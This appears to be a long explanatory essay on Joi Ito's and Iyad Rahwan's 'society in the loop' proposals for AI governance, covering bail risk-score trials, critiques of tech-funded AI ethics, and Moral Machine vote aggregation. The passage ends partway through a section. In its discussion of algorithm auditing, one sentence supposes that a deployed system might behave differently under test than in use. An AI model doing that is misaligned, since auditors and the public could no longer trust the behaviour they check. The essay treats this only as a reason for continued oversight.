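# Joi Ito's "society in the loop" proposal for governing AI

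## The 2016 essay and the idea it took from Iyad Rahwan

Society in the loop is a proposal for governing artificial intelligence (AI) in which the members of a society would help train the automated systems that make decisions about them, test those systems' behavior, and keep the power to correct it. Joi Ito presented the idea to a general audience on 23 June 2016, in a short essay on his personal website. Ito was a venture capitalist, activist and entrepreneur who had directed the MIT Media Lab, an interdisciplinary research laboratory, since 2011, according to NEC's interview with him, *Social Vision in the Age of AI*.

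Ito took the phrase from Iyad Rahwan, an associate professor at the lab who led its Scalable Cooperation group. The lab's notice for Rahwan's talk *Why we need a new, algorithmic social contract* places his work between computer science and the social sciences. Ito heard him use the phrase while describing a new survey on self-driving cars, and credits him at the end of the essay with the phrase and "many ideas". Rahwan published his own essay that August. A year later he set out the full theory in a peer-reviewed paper, *Society-in-the-loop* (2017), and thanked Ito, among others, for comments that helped shape it. In June 2016 Ito had the phrase and a political analogy for it, but the theory of a social contract came later and is Rahwan's.

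### Who trains the machine

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers feed it examples, and a learning algorithm repeatedly shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error in the model's outputs. After enough rounds, the model gives useful answers on new cases. Nobody writes its rules by hand, but Ito points out that people still choose which data to use, how to weight it, which learning algorithm to run, and how to set the parameters.

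He complains that the people who make these choices know machine learning but usually not the field where the model will be used. Experts in that field tend to join at the end, to test a finished product. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) had already described much the same division of labour, in which skilled practitioners collect the data and build the model, while the domain experts who will use it have little part in making it.

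Ito illustrates the harm with crime data from places where police may "stop and frisk" pedestrians. Officers who search one community more than others will record more offences there, and a model trained on those records will rate the community as more criminal than it is. Someone who knows policing might spot this problem in the data, but an engineer could easily miss it. In an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Ito (2018) added a case from his colleague Joy Buolamwini, who found that software for classifying gender from faces worked well on white men but less well on women and people of colour, especially women of colour.

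Part of this complaint is out of date, because AI labs now hire the experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate to civil rights attorneys, and platforms such as Mercor placing doctors, lawyers and engineers with labs to teach and grade models. This probably does much to fix a shortage of expertise, at least for companies with the money. But the experts answer to the labs that choose them. A reader anticipated this problem in a comment under Ito's essay, writing that machine learning might be a fine tool for picking the domain experts who train it, and then asking, "But who will train it to select the trainer?"

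### Human in the loop, and lensing

Human-in-the-loop learning brings in the domain expert earlier. Either the expert trains the model, or the model learns by interacting with the expert during training. Ito learned about it from Karthik Dinakar, a Media Lab researcher whom he calls "my AI tutor". Dinakar's own method is called lensing, and the doctoral thesis *Lensing Machines* (Dinakar, 2017) defines a lens as a mapping between the patterns a machine finds in data and how a human expert sees the same data.

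The method rests on the claim that when people interpret the same text differently, the differences may be systematic, and a model should be able to represent them. Dinakar and Lieberman (2022) argue this in *Lensing Machines*, a later paper with the same main title. For example, an adult may read a teenager's account of an aggressive exchange with another teenager as serious bullying, while other teenagers read it as mere drama. Conventional practice treats such differences as labelling errors that a large enough dataset will average out.

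Their main worked example uses transcripts from an online crisis-counselling service. It starts with a topic model, a statistical technique that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and each transcript is a mixture of topics. The model does not identify what a topic means, so the researchers show a therapist the top 20 words in each one and ask for full sentences that use them. For a topic made up of family words, the therapist might write "why does my mom always support my sister?" and label the topic "thwarted family belonging". The therapist discards topics with no clinical meaning, such as a group of chat abbreviations.

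The labels are then extended to the whole collection. Let θ(t,k) be the share of transcript t that topic k takes up. If θ(t,k) reaches a threshold the therapist has set, say 0.30, the transcript gets the label for that topic and ψ(t,k) = 1. Otherwise ψ(t,k) = 0. The table of ψ values is the therapist's lens. The researchers feed it back into the model along with the new sentences, run the model again, and repeat the cycle a couple of times. The practical attraction is that the therapist never has to annotate thousands of transcripts one by one.

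The lens changes with the informant. Dinakar and Lieberman also describe a support website for distressed teenagers, where a psychiatrist may recognise a known function of self-harm in one cluster of behaviour, while an advertiser may see nothing useful for selling ads. Lensing deals with this by producing a separate model for each point of view. That works well for a summary on a counsellor's screen, but it doesn't help when a single rule, such as a traffic law, has to bind everybody. Ito calls society in the loop "a scaled up version" of human in the loop. That description seems too quick, because a society has many lenses where an expert has one, and somebody has to decide what happens when they conflict.

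### What Ito asked for

An argument over whether machines could replace judges prompted Ito to propose that the public train such a machine in a way that made people feel it fairly represented their diverse values. He compared the result to an ideal government, whose citizens feel informed and engaged enough to let it exercise power, believe that it represents them, and accept that they are ultimately responsible for what it does. People might regard a machine the same way if they had trained it and could see how it worked. Ito hoped the shared responsibility would also help settle who answers for the damage when a self-driving car crashes.

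The proposal's weak point is that it relies so much on what people feel. Citizens can feel well represented by a government that treats some of them badly, and the same is presumably true of a machine. As a partial safeguard, Ito says the public must be able to test and audit the machine's values and behaviour. He thinks people would have to do this from the outside, by putting questions to the machine or watching it act. Traditional software is a series of rules that a person can read, but a trained model is "more like a brain", and inspecting its bits will not reveal what it would do.

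In his closing paragraph, Ito asks for more than input, audit and control. He says that finding ways to train a machine "to appear ethical" would not be enough. He wants machine learning tools to be available to everyone, with an open and inclusive dialogue about their use, and he wants to redistribute the power that advances in AI will bring. Redistributing power is the most radical demand in the essay and the least developed, since Ito describes no mechanism for it and doesn't identify who would give up power or what institution would make them. A company could poll the public, train a model on the answers, and still keep the model, the profits and the right to change it later, which is plainly less than Ito wanted.

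The version that reached the press that autumn was milder, since it was about getting philosophers and engineers to talk rather than giving the public control. *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times report of September 2016, mentioned the lab's discussions of "society in the loop" and reported that Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, might fund its research on the social and economic effects of AI. Ito told the newspaper that computer scientists had been bad at dealing with social scientists and philosophers, and that the lab wanted to support social scientists whose research would feed into policy. In October, after a conversation with President Barack Obama for Wired, he told MIT News of a "critical need to build societal values into AI".

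### Rahwan's algorithmic social contract

Rahwan also begins with the human in the loop, but he draws on control engineering as well as machine learning. In control engineering, the human is mostly a supervisor who watches an automatic system run, steps in when it goes wrong, and is accountable for any harm it causes.

Both jobs presuppose that everyone knows what misbehaviour would be. For a system with a narrow purpose they more or less do. An algorithm that filters the news for millions of readers is a different matter, because those readers disagree about what it ought to be doing in the first place, and a supervisor has no agreed standard to hold it to. Rahwan therefore adds a term and writes the proposal as an equation, with SITL for society in the loop and HITL for human in the loop:

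SITL = HITL + Social Contract

The added term, "social contract", comes from political philosophy. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau each held, in different ways, that rulers get their authority from an agreement among the people they rule. Rahwan describes the algorithmic social contract as "a pact between various human stakeholders, mediated by machines", but in his closing lines he calls it a contract between humans and the algorithms that govern them. The first description fits his argument better, since an algorithm has no interests of its own to bargain for.

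The parties have to agree on trade-offs between values, such as how much privacy to give up for more security, and on which groups get the benefits and which bear the burdens. A society could agree on how much privacy to give up and still disagree bitterly about which groups should give it up.

People's values have to be known before any bargaining can start. Rahwan suggests learning them through polls and purpose-built websites, and also measuring them from existing data, for example with software that gauges anger on social media when an AI system does something people find wrong. He grants that these approaches have limits. An obvious one is that people who post about a scandal are not a fair sample of the people it affects.

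For the negotiation, he points to computational social choice, a field that studies algorithms for combining many people's preferences into one decision and for dividing goods fairly. Engineers could build these algorithms directly into a system, but someone would still have to make the political choice of which rule to use for combining preferences. Different rules can produce different winners from the same votes, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-20th century that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet even a short list of reasonable-looking conditions in every case.

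Rahwan's other route is to work out what rational people would accept, without counting votes. His example is an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben for cars that cannot avoid harming someone. Leben borrows John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", under which people choose the rule before knowing whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian. On Rawls's account, they would choose the action that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible, a principle called maximin. Suppose swerving gives the passenger a 60% chance of survival and the pedestrian 55%, while braking gives them 95% and 30%. Braking saves more lives on average, 1.25 against 1.15. Under maximin the car should still swerve, because the person with the lower chance of survival then has a 55% chance rather than 30%. The public has no say in this calculation, so it differs considerably from Ito's idea of a machine trained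 by the public, though it belongs to the social contract tradition.

Once there is an agreement, someone has to check that the system keeps to it. Rahwan agrees with Ito that reading the code is of little use. His more specific reason is that discrimination often emerges only when an algorithm processes data. He argues that investigators should judge an algorithm by its behavior, as they do with people. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney did this by searching for names on the web, and showed that names common among African Americans brought up advertisements hinting at an arrest record. Professional "algorithm auditors" could run such tests routinely, for instance by sending sample job applications through a recruitment system. They would have to keep testing after a system's release, because it might behave differently under test. Rahwan also takes up Amitai and Oren Etzioni's proposal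 for oversight programs that would monitor other programs in operation. Such a program might measure the bias of a news filter in real time and raise an alarm when it passed a set level.

Ito's essay had already outlined some of this, especially the auditing. Rahwan's main addition is negotiation. Ito had noted that machines, like governments, will face "competing and conflicting interests", but he did not develop the point. Rahwan builds his theory around those conflicts. He makes the same point against the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who had proposed "algorithmic regulation", in which officials define a desired outcome, measure it continuously and adjust the rules to reach it. Rahwan accepts the scheme but thinks that identifying and negotiating the outcome is itself a hard problem.

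Rahwan is also more modest than Ito about what being in the loop would involve. It would resemble public feedback on legislation more than a person correcting individual decisions, and it would run at about that speed. He calls the paper a "conceptual framework". He lists candidate tools without choosing among them, and leaves others to build the institutions that would use them. The phrase was still in use in 2026, when *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* presented society in the loop as a current paradigm for design and explained it as treating society as "an active participant in shaping AI design, development, deployment, and use". That is closer to Ito's aspiration than to Rahwan's contract, since participation alone doesn't settle a dispute.

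### Lippmann's objection

Rahwan himself raises the most serious objection, which comes from Walter Lippmann's *The Phantom Public* (1925). Lippmann, an American journalist, argued that democratic theory asks the impossible of citizens. One civics textbook he had read covered everything from city sewers to Indian opium, but did not explain how a person with a job and children could keep up with it all, or how to choose on a given day between the problems of the Brooklyn subway and those of the Manchurian Railway. Lippmann followed public affairs for a living and could not keep up either. Rahwan notes that expertise does not solve the problem, because a specialist in medicine is a layman on monetary policy.

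Lippmann concluded that the public should not try to deal with the substance of problems. It can support one side in a crisis, judging by rough outward signs of who is acting reasonably. He wrote that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Rahwan quotes that line and a statement that public opinion is "not a rational force". The 1925 text has "an irrational force", and in the same sentence Lippmann allows that good institutions and leadership might put this force behind workable law.

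If Lippmann is right, Ito's proposal has a problem, because training a machine to make bail decisions means dealing with the substance of those decisions. Rahwan finds much merit in the argument but says it misses the public's second role, shaping moral values and norms. Experts can influence those norms by supplying facts, as they have about exercise and recycling, but they cannot dictate them. The norms also have to inform the measures by which a society judges its experts or its algorithms. On this view, the public can have a say in which mistakes count as the worst without knowing how a risk score works.

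Rahwan's reply is a good one, though Lippmann had not overlooked morality. He complained in part of a chapter that "There are too many moral codes", and argued that politics begins where standards conflict. Appealing to the public's norms doesn't answer him without some way to settle those conflicts, so Rahwan's reply depends on his theory of negotiation. Lippmann preferred that the parties directly involved reach a settlement by consent, because he thought only they knew what the trouble was. Rahwan's bargaining stakeholders look more like those parties than like the general public that Ito wanted to put in charge of the training.

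## Bail and parole: the essay's main example and Ito's change of mind

Ito used two routine criminal justice decisions, bail and parole, to argue for public training. A judge setting bail decides whether an accused person can go home before trial, and on what terms. A parole board decides whether a prisoner can leave early. Both decisions depend heavily on a guess about what someone will do once free, so people would understandably want a machine to make it.

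### The argument about judges

The argument arose at a meeting of philosophers, clergy and technologists. Ito thought it "quite reasonable" to assume that machines could decide bail and parole much more accurately than humans. He and some others proposed replacing judges with machines for these decisions. A philosopher and several of the clergy disagreed. They granted that the idea might feel right to a utilitarian, who judges an arrangement by its results, but they held that a society needs human judges even more than it needs the correct answer.

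Ito set aside the question of whether only results count, and took the objection as a sign that a machine judge would need public acceptance. He offered two remedies. One was to put a human in the loop, so the machine would assist a judge, who would still make the decision. Ito thought this might work but saw two ways it could fail. In medicine and aviation, people wrongly overrule machines often enough that it may make sense to stop them in some cases. Or the judge might grow complacent and let the machine run the system. The other remedy was society in the loop, in which the public would train the machine.

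This does not answer the clergy's claim that the judge should be human, which is different from saying that the public would refuse anything else. A defendant who wants another person to hear her out would still face a machine, even if her neighbours had helped to train it.

### How bad are human judges?

Ito's example of poor human judgment was a study of parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, divided each day into three sessions, separated by the judges' two food breaks. At the start of a session, the judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time. The rate fell gradually to nearly zero, then jumped back to about 65% after the break. The data covered more than 1,000 decisions by eight experienced judges on 50 days, according to Columbia Business School's *How extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*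 (2011).

The effect is very large and probably overstated. Sessions varied in length, so the last points on the curve rest on fewer cases, and on most days the rate did not quite reach zero, as National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* points out. Critics also objected that the boards did not hear cases in random order, since prisoners without a lawyer, who do worse anyway, tended to come last before a break. The researchers replied that the pattern persisted when they allowed for this, and Ito's essay acknowledges the dispute. Even at face value, the study shows only that the judges were inconsistent. It didn't test whether a rate of 65% or zero was closer to the right answer, or compare the judges with a machine.

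Much better evidence for Ito's assumption appeared in 2018, when Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a study of bail decisions in New York City. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain how Kleinberg's team handled this problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the defendants whom lenient judges released could stand in for similar defendants whom strict judges jailed. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team ran simulations under a range of assumptions.

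Judges were especially bad with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk rather than starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk defendants arrested for something minor tended to go free. In simulation, the algorithm could cut crime (here mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities.

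A model trained to imitate the judges also did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general habits without their lapses. Other research suggests that these habits are simple. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of the participating judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that judicial reasoning may naturally become rule-like when judges have little time and information. This weakens the clergy's case somewhat, since a hurried judge who relies on two cues gives the defendant little human consideration.

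Kleinberg's result is the best case for the algorithm, but it comes from a simulation in which the algorithm makes the final decision. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about the judges' goals. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm where they made those errors was a clear improvement, but whether it was better to replace them in every decision depended on how one weighed jailing against crime.

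### What happened when courts tried a score

Courts in the United States mostly use pretrial risk assessments that are simpler than Kleinberg's algorithm. These are statistical scores that estimate how likely an accused person is to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Judges in dozens of jurisdictions receive one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses nine facts about a person's age, charges and criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime, and a warning flag for violence. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as cash bail or release without payment.

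Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in the first randomized field trial of such a tool, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores only if the case number ended in an even digit, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score changed judges' decisions. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, judges released 45% without payment when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But new crime was 28% with the score and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly. Danser and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that the score separated high-risk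 from low-risk people poorly and that bail deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from 3 January 2020 county staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody.

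Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the same trial to ask how often each way of deciding goes wrong. A false positive is a demand for cash bail from someone who would have behaved well if released without it. A false negative is a release without payment that ends in misconduct. The measure is

loss = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

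where ℓ is the number of bad releases that count as much as one needless demand for cash. A community could reasonably vote on ℓ. It is a case of what Rahwan had in mind when he answered Lippmann that the public can help decide which mistakes are worst.

With both errors weighted equally, showing judges the score made no significant difference. Judges went against its recommendation in just over 30% of cases, and when they disagreed, the score was usually harsher. In a 2024 preprint covering 1,891 cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges with the score alone, for values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100. The judges did better when ℓ was at least 1.63 for missed court dates and at least 0.35 for violent crime. Below those values the comparison was inconclusive, so in this county a vote on ℓ could not have justified replacing the judges with the score.

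The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model, to decide from the same inputs, and it too imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. Llama 3 is now old, and a current model that could read the whole case file might do considerably better. The improvement would probably be smaller if the model were given only a short list of facts about age and record.

Results from Utah, by contrast, suggest that the score made judges less harsh. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a trial of the same score in four counties. Cases in which the judge demanded cash although the PSA would have recommended release made up 52.7% of all cases decided without the score and 46.1% of those decided with it. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the stronger the case for showing these judges the score, so the public's values could affect that choice.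 The clergy wanted to keep a human judge, but the Utah judges never met the defendants. They decided from paper files, with no hearing and no statement from the defendant.

The evidence on keeping a human in the loop is more favorable than Ito expected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign so far that judges rely too heavily on scores. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses a study in which Virginia judges changed their sentencing when they first received a risk tool but relied on it less over time. Ito's worry that judges would wrongly overrule the algorithm has more support. In research on 62 judges, weaker judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. But some of the judges beat the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they noticed useful details such as aggravating circumstances. Forbidding judges to overrule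 the algorithm would therefore prevent good decisions as well as bad ones.

### Why agreement on values doesn't repair the data

None of these trials removes a problem that Ito had raised with his stop-and-frisk example. For instance, two districts might each have 1,000 residents, of whom 100 commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol one district heavily and catch 60 of its offenders, but catch only 20 in the other. The true rate of offending is 10% in both, but a model trained on arrests would estimate 6% in the first and 2% in the second. It would therefore rate a resident of the heavily patrolled district as three times the risk.

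Suppose the residents of both districts, after months of debate, agree unanimously that the court should supervise anyone whose risk is above 5%. The model puts everyone from the first district under supervision and no one from the second, although the agreed rule would treat them identically. An audit may well miss this. If the auditors compare the predictions with later arrests, they are relying on the same police, so the predictions will look accurate.

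The correction would be simple if anyone knew the share of offenders caught, since 6% divided by 0.6 and 2% divided by 0.2 both give 10%. But arrest records leave out the people the police missed, so a tool that predicts new crime can be unfair even if a society fully agrees on its values. Missed court dates are safer to predict because they depend much less on where the police patrol, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that use them.

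### From prediction to causes

In 2016 Ito treated biased crime data as a flaw that better trainers might catch. By December 2017 he was questioning whether courts should use models to predict individual behaviour at all. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018), which Ito co-wrote, argues that the debate over bias and accuracy has missed the main question of what the tools are for. The paper's co-authors included Karthik Dinakar, whose lensing method had given Ito his model of a human in the loop.

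They begin with the 1920s, when risk assessment meant a clinician looking for ways to rehabilitate an offender. In the 1970s, statisticians replaced this with regression, a method that finds the weighted mix of facts that best predicts an outcome. They used mainly facts that nobody can change, such as a criminal record. Later tools added things that a court might do something about, such as unemployment or drug use, but still used regression. Regression shows what tends to accompany rearrest, which may be quite different from what causes it. Machine learning is more powerful but has the same limitation.

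Barabas and colleagues borrow an example to show why the difference matters. Intensive policing leads to more rearrests and makes people resent the police. Resentment then predicts rearrest very well, but a court that sends resentful people to therapy won't reduce rearrests, because the intensive policing continues. Jail can also increase the risk it is meant to contain, because people lose their jobs and their family ties weaken. A high risk score that leads to detention may therefore make the predicted outcome more likely.

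They would instead use machine learning to search the data for factors closely linked to reoffending. Researchers could then run experiments to test whether changing those factors reduces crime. For example, one randomized trial in Philadelphia found that light community supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision by law enforcement.

The later trials mostly support this argument. If bail changes the behaviour of only 5% of defendants, even a perfect prediction of who will offend would not help a judge much. Imai and colleagues make a similar point more formally by dividing defendants into people who would not offend either way, people whom cash bail would stop from offending, people whom it would push into offending, and people who would offend either way. A risk score predicts only what happens on release without bail, so it cannot distinguish people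 whom bail would stop from people who would offend either way. But Imai and colleagues propose a better way of weighing individual decisions, whereas Barabas and colleagues wanted to move away from scoring individuals.

The alternative has two problems. The results of an experiment that counts rearrests still depend on where the police choose to look, so the problem illustrated by the two invented districts would arise here too. Research into the causes of crime also takes years, while a judge has to decide about someone within hours of their arrest.

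Ito made the argument to a wider audience in a 2018 column for Wired, *AI isn't a crystal ball, but it might be a mirror*. He wrote that societies were using algorithms to predict what people would do, when they should be using them to examine their own institutions. For instance, he wanted to know what had caused someone to miss a court date. He conceded that prediction can be useful and that understanding causes would not fix everything. But he warned that predictions about vulnerable people risk "moving more power from the governed to the governing", which he thought conflicted with democracy.

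The column shares that concern for public power with the 2016 essay but raises a different question. In 2016 Ito asked how people could train and audit a machine that sets bail. If the main issue is purpose, they first have to decide whether a court should predict their behaviour at all, and what it should do with the prediction. If the public is involved only in the training, someone else has already made that choice. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* likewise treats "choosing to engage in a prediction" as a value judgment, along with the choice of what to predict. People can also decide that a court should not make such predictions. The Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025) calls for a moratorium on any use of AI in the criminal legal system that would affect people's liberty.

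### The ethics fund and Ochigame's charge

By the time of the column, Ito was also helping to direct funding for research on such questions. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which supported a joint project of the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had raised $26 million by 2017, according to the Knight Foundation's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022). Its donors were Reid Hoffman, the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and Luminate, which the Omidyar Group founded.

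Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group, attacked this work in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept in December 2019. Ochigame charged that the "ethical AI" movement Ito championed served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally binding restrictions. In Ochigame's account, technology companies could accept voluntary principles, or mild laws requiring technical adjustments for bias, but they opposed laws that would curb or ban a product. Research on making algorithms fairer suited them because it assumed that the algorithms would stay in use.

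Ochigame's main evidence concerns bail. In 2018, California was considering a bill to abolish cash bail and expand the use of risk scores. The Partnership on AI drafted a statement on the bill. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded the group, and the Media Lab had joined it. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed the scores outright and thought the draft treated them as a technical problem that better data could solve. The final statement added that many experts thought it unjust to detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. This was close to what the clergy had told Ito but well short of what his researchers wanted, and they urged him to leave the group.

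Ito's messages, which Ochigame quotes, complicate the charge. Writing to David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, Ito complained about the Partnership that "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that seemed to work badly, citing bail scores as an example. He added that he had concerns about self-regulation. In another message, he wrote that Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's co-founder, had meant it to be more than "white washing". Ito did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment. He had resigned from MIT earlier in 2019 over his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking.

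The messages make it hard to believe that Ito was just saying what the companies wanted, and his paper and column had already criticised predictive scores in public. Ochigame's case is also weaker on bail, since none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial risk tools, as Ochigame acknowledges. But the charge does not depend on Ito's being insincere. Ochigame seems right to object that friendly criticism of executives went along with asking them for money, and that the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership after Ito had privately conceded that it was diluting the lab's objections.

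## Self-driving cars and chatbots: can the public train a machine?

### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

Ito's essay opens with research on self-driving cars, where it is easier to picture the public training a machine than in a courtroom. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of about 1,900 people living in the United States, who were paid 25 cents each. Participants considered crashes in which a car cannot avoid killing someone. *Science* published the study in June 2016.

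In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. Approval did not drop much when people imagined themselves in the car with a relative.

They were much less keen to buy such a car. Participants who imagined riding with a family member rated how likely they were to buy each kind, out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 as something to buy themselves.

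Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, meaning that everyone is tempted to free-ride on other people's good behaviour. Governments often solve such problems by making good behaviour compulsory, but these participants mostly opposed a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, a law that put people off buying them could cause more deaths than it prevented.

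The answers are hypothetical and date from 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the reluctance to buy might not last, so the direction of the gap is more believable than its size. The gap still complicates Ito's proposal, because the same people would train the car differently as citizens and as customers. Ito wanted a machine that reflected the public's values but did not say which set of answers should count.

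### Forty million decisions

A survey of a few hundred people can test only a few considerations at once. To test more, Rahwan's group built the Moral Machine, a website that went live in the same month as Ito's essay. A visitor sees 13 accidents in which a car's brakes have failed, and for each one chooses between the outcome if the car stays on course and the outcome if it swerves. The site draws on about 26 million possible dilemmas, which vary in nine factors, including the number of lives, age, sex, social status and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

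In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over all the others. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, so visitors saved the younger group roughly three times in four. Visitors also strongly preferred saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Their preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

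The researchers then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern is mainly Latin America, France and territories with French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, where people also strongly preferred saving women. Respondents from countries with a weaker rule of law were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

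So a carmaker that sells in both Japan and Brazil has at least two publics to satisfy. It also wouldn't know quite whose views it had, because visitors chose to come to the site and, as Awad and colleagues concede, may not match the population of each country. Forty million decisions make the estimates very precise but don't correct for this self-selection.

### From votes to a decision rule

The Moral Machine was built to study people, but some of the researchers saw that its data could also guide a car's decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18.3 million of the Moral Machine's comparisons, from 1.3 million voters. Rahwan was a co-author, and the ethics fund that Ito helped direct paid for part of the work.

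Their system describes each outcome as a list of 23 numbers, x, which record such things as how many girls, doctors or dogs would die. Each voter has a matching list of weights, β. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the voter's score for the outcome, β·x. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives only a probability that a voter will choose outcome X over outcome Z:

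P(X over Z) = Φ(β·X − β·Z)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. It equals one half when the scores are the same and approaches 1 as X's score rises further above the other. A learning algorithm finds the weights that make each voter's clicks most probable, and the system then averages everyone's weights into one list. In an emergency, if the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter, it would compute a score for each outcome and choose the outcome with the highest score.

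An invented example shows why combining preferences is hard. Suppose 100 voters rank three policies:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 20 | C | B | A |

If the policy with the most first choices wins, A wins. But A loses to B head to head, 55 to 45, and to C by the same margin. B beats C 80 to 20, so B wins if the policies are compared in pairs. B also wins the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. B gets 135 points, A gets 90 and C gets 75. The voters' preferences are the same in every count, so the voting rule determines which policy wins.

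Noothigattu and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to remove the problem. For their kind of model, the option with the highest score is a winner under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including the ones in the example.

However, they apply the theorem to the averaged model, after the system has replaced 1.3 million people with a single set of weights. Averaging has already removed the split between the 45 voters and the other 55, so it can no longer lead different voting rules to different results. In effect, the decision to average determines how people's views are combined, which makes it as political as the choice of a voting rule.

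To check how much the averaging distorts the result, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voter models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is a good result if the Borda count gives the right answer. The voter models are also rough, since each is based on about 14 clicks. In the researchers' simulations, even with 30 comparisons per voter, the method reached the correct group decision only 84.3% of the time.

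Averaging also disadvantages minorities. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) model a population split into a majority and a minority, where the members of each group all agree. Their model implies that a 30% minority gets its way in less than 30% of disputed cases, and that it does worse the more its views differ from the majority's. It wins about 26% of disputed cases if the groups disagree about half of all cases, and only about 13% if they disagree about five-sixths of them.

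Strategic answers make this worse. The majority can exaggerate its position to cancel out the minority's influence, and in any stable outcome it wins every dispute. That is probably a worst case, because real groups are less uniform and millions of website visitors would struggle to coordinate. The minority's shortfall when everyone answers honestly is harder to dismiss. One alternative is to pick a voter at random and follow that person's preferences. This gives a minority its proportional share and removes any reason to lie, but few people would want a lottery to decide whose ethics a car follows.

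### Objections to taking ethics from polls

Critics have also questioned the answers people gave. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that Moral Machine users could not say that a car should ignore sex, age or status. They put similar choices to American and British participants, and gave some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. When participants did not have that option, 87.7% chose to save women rather than men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when they could.

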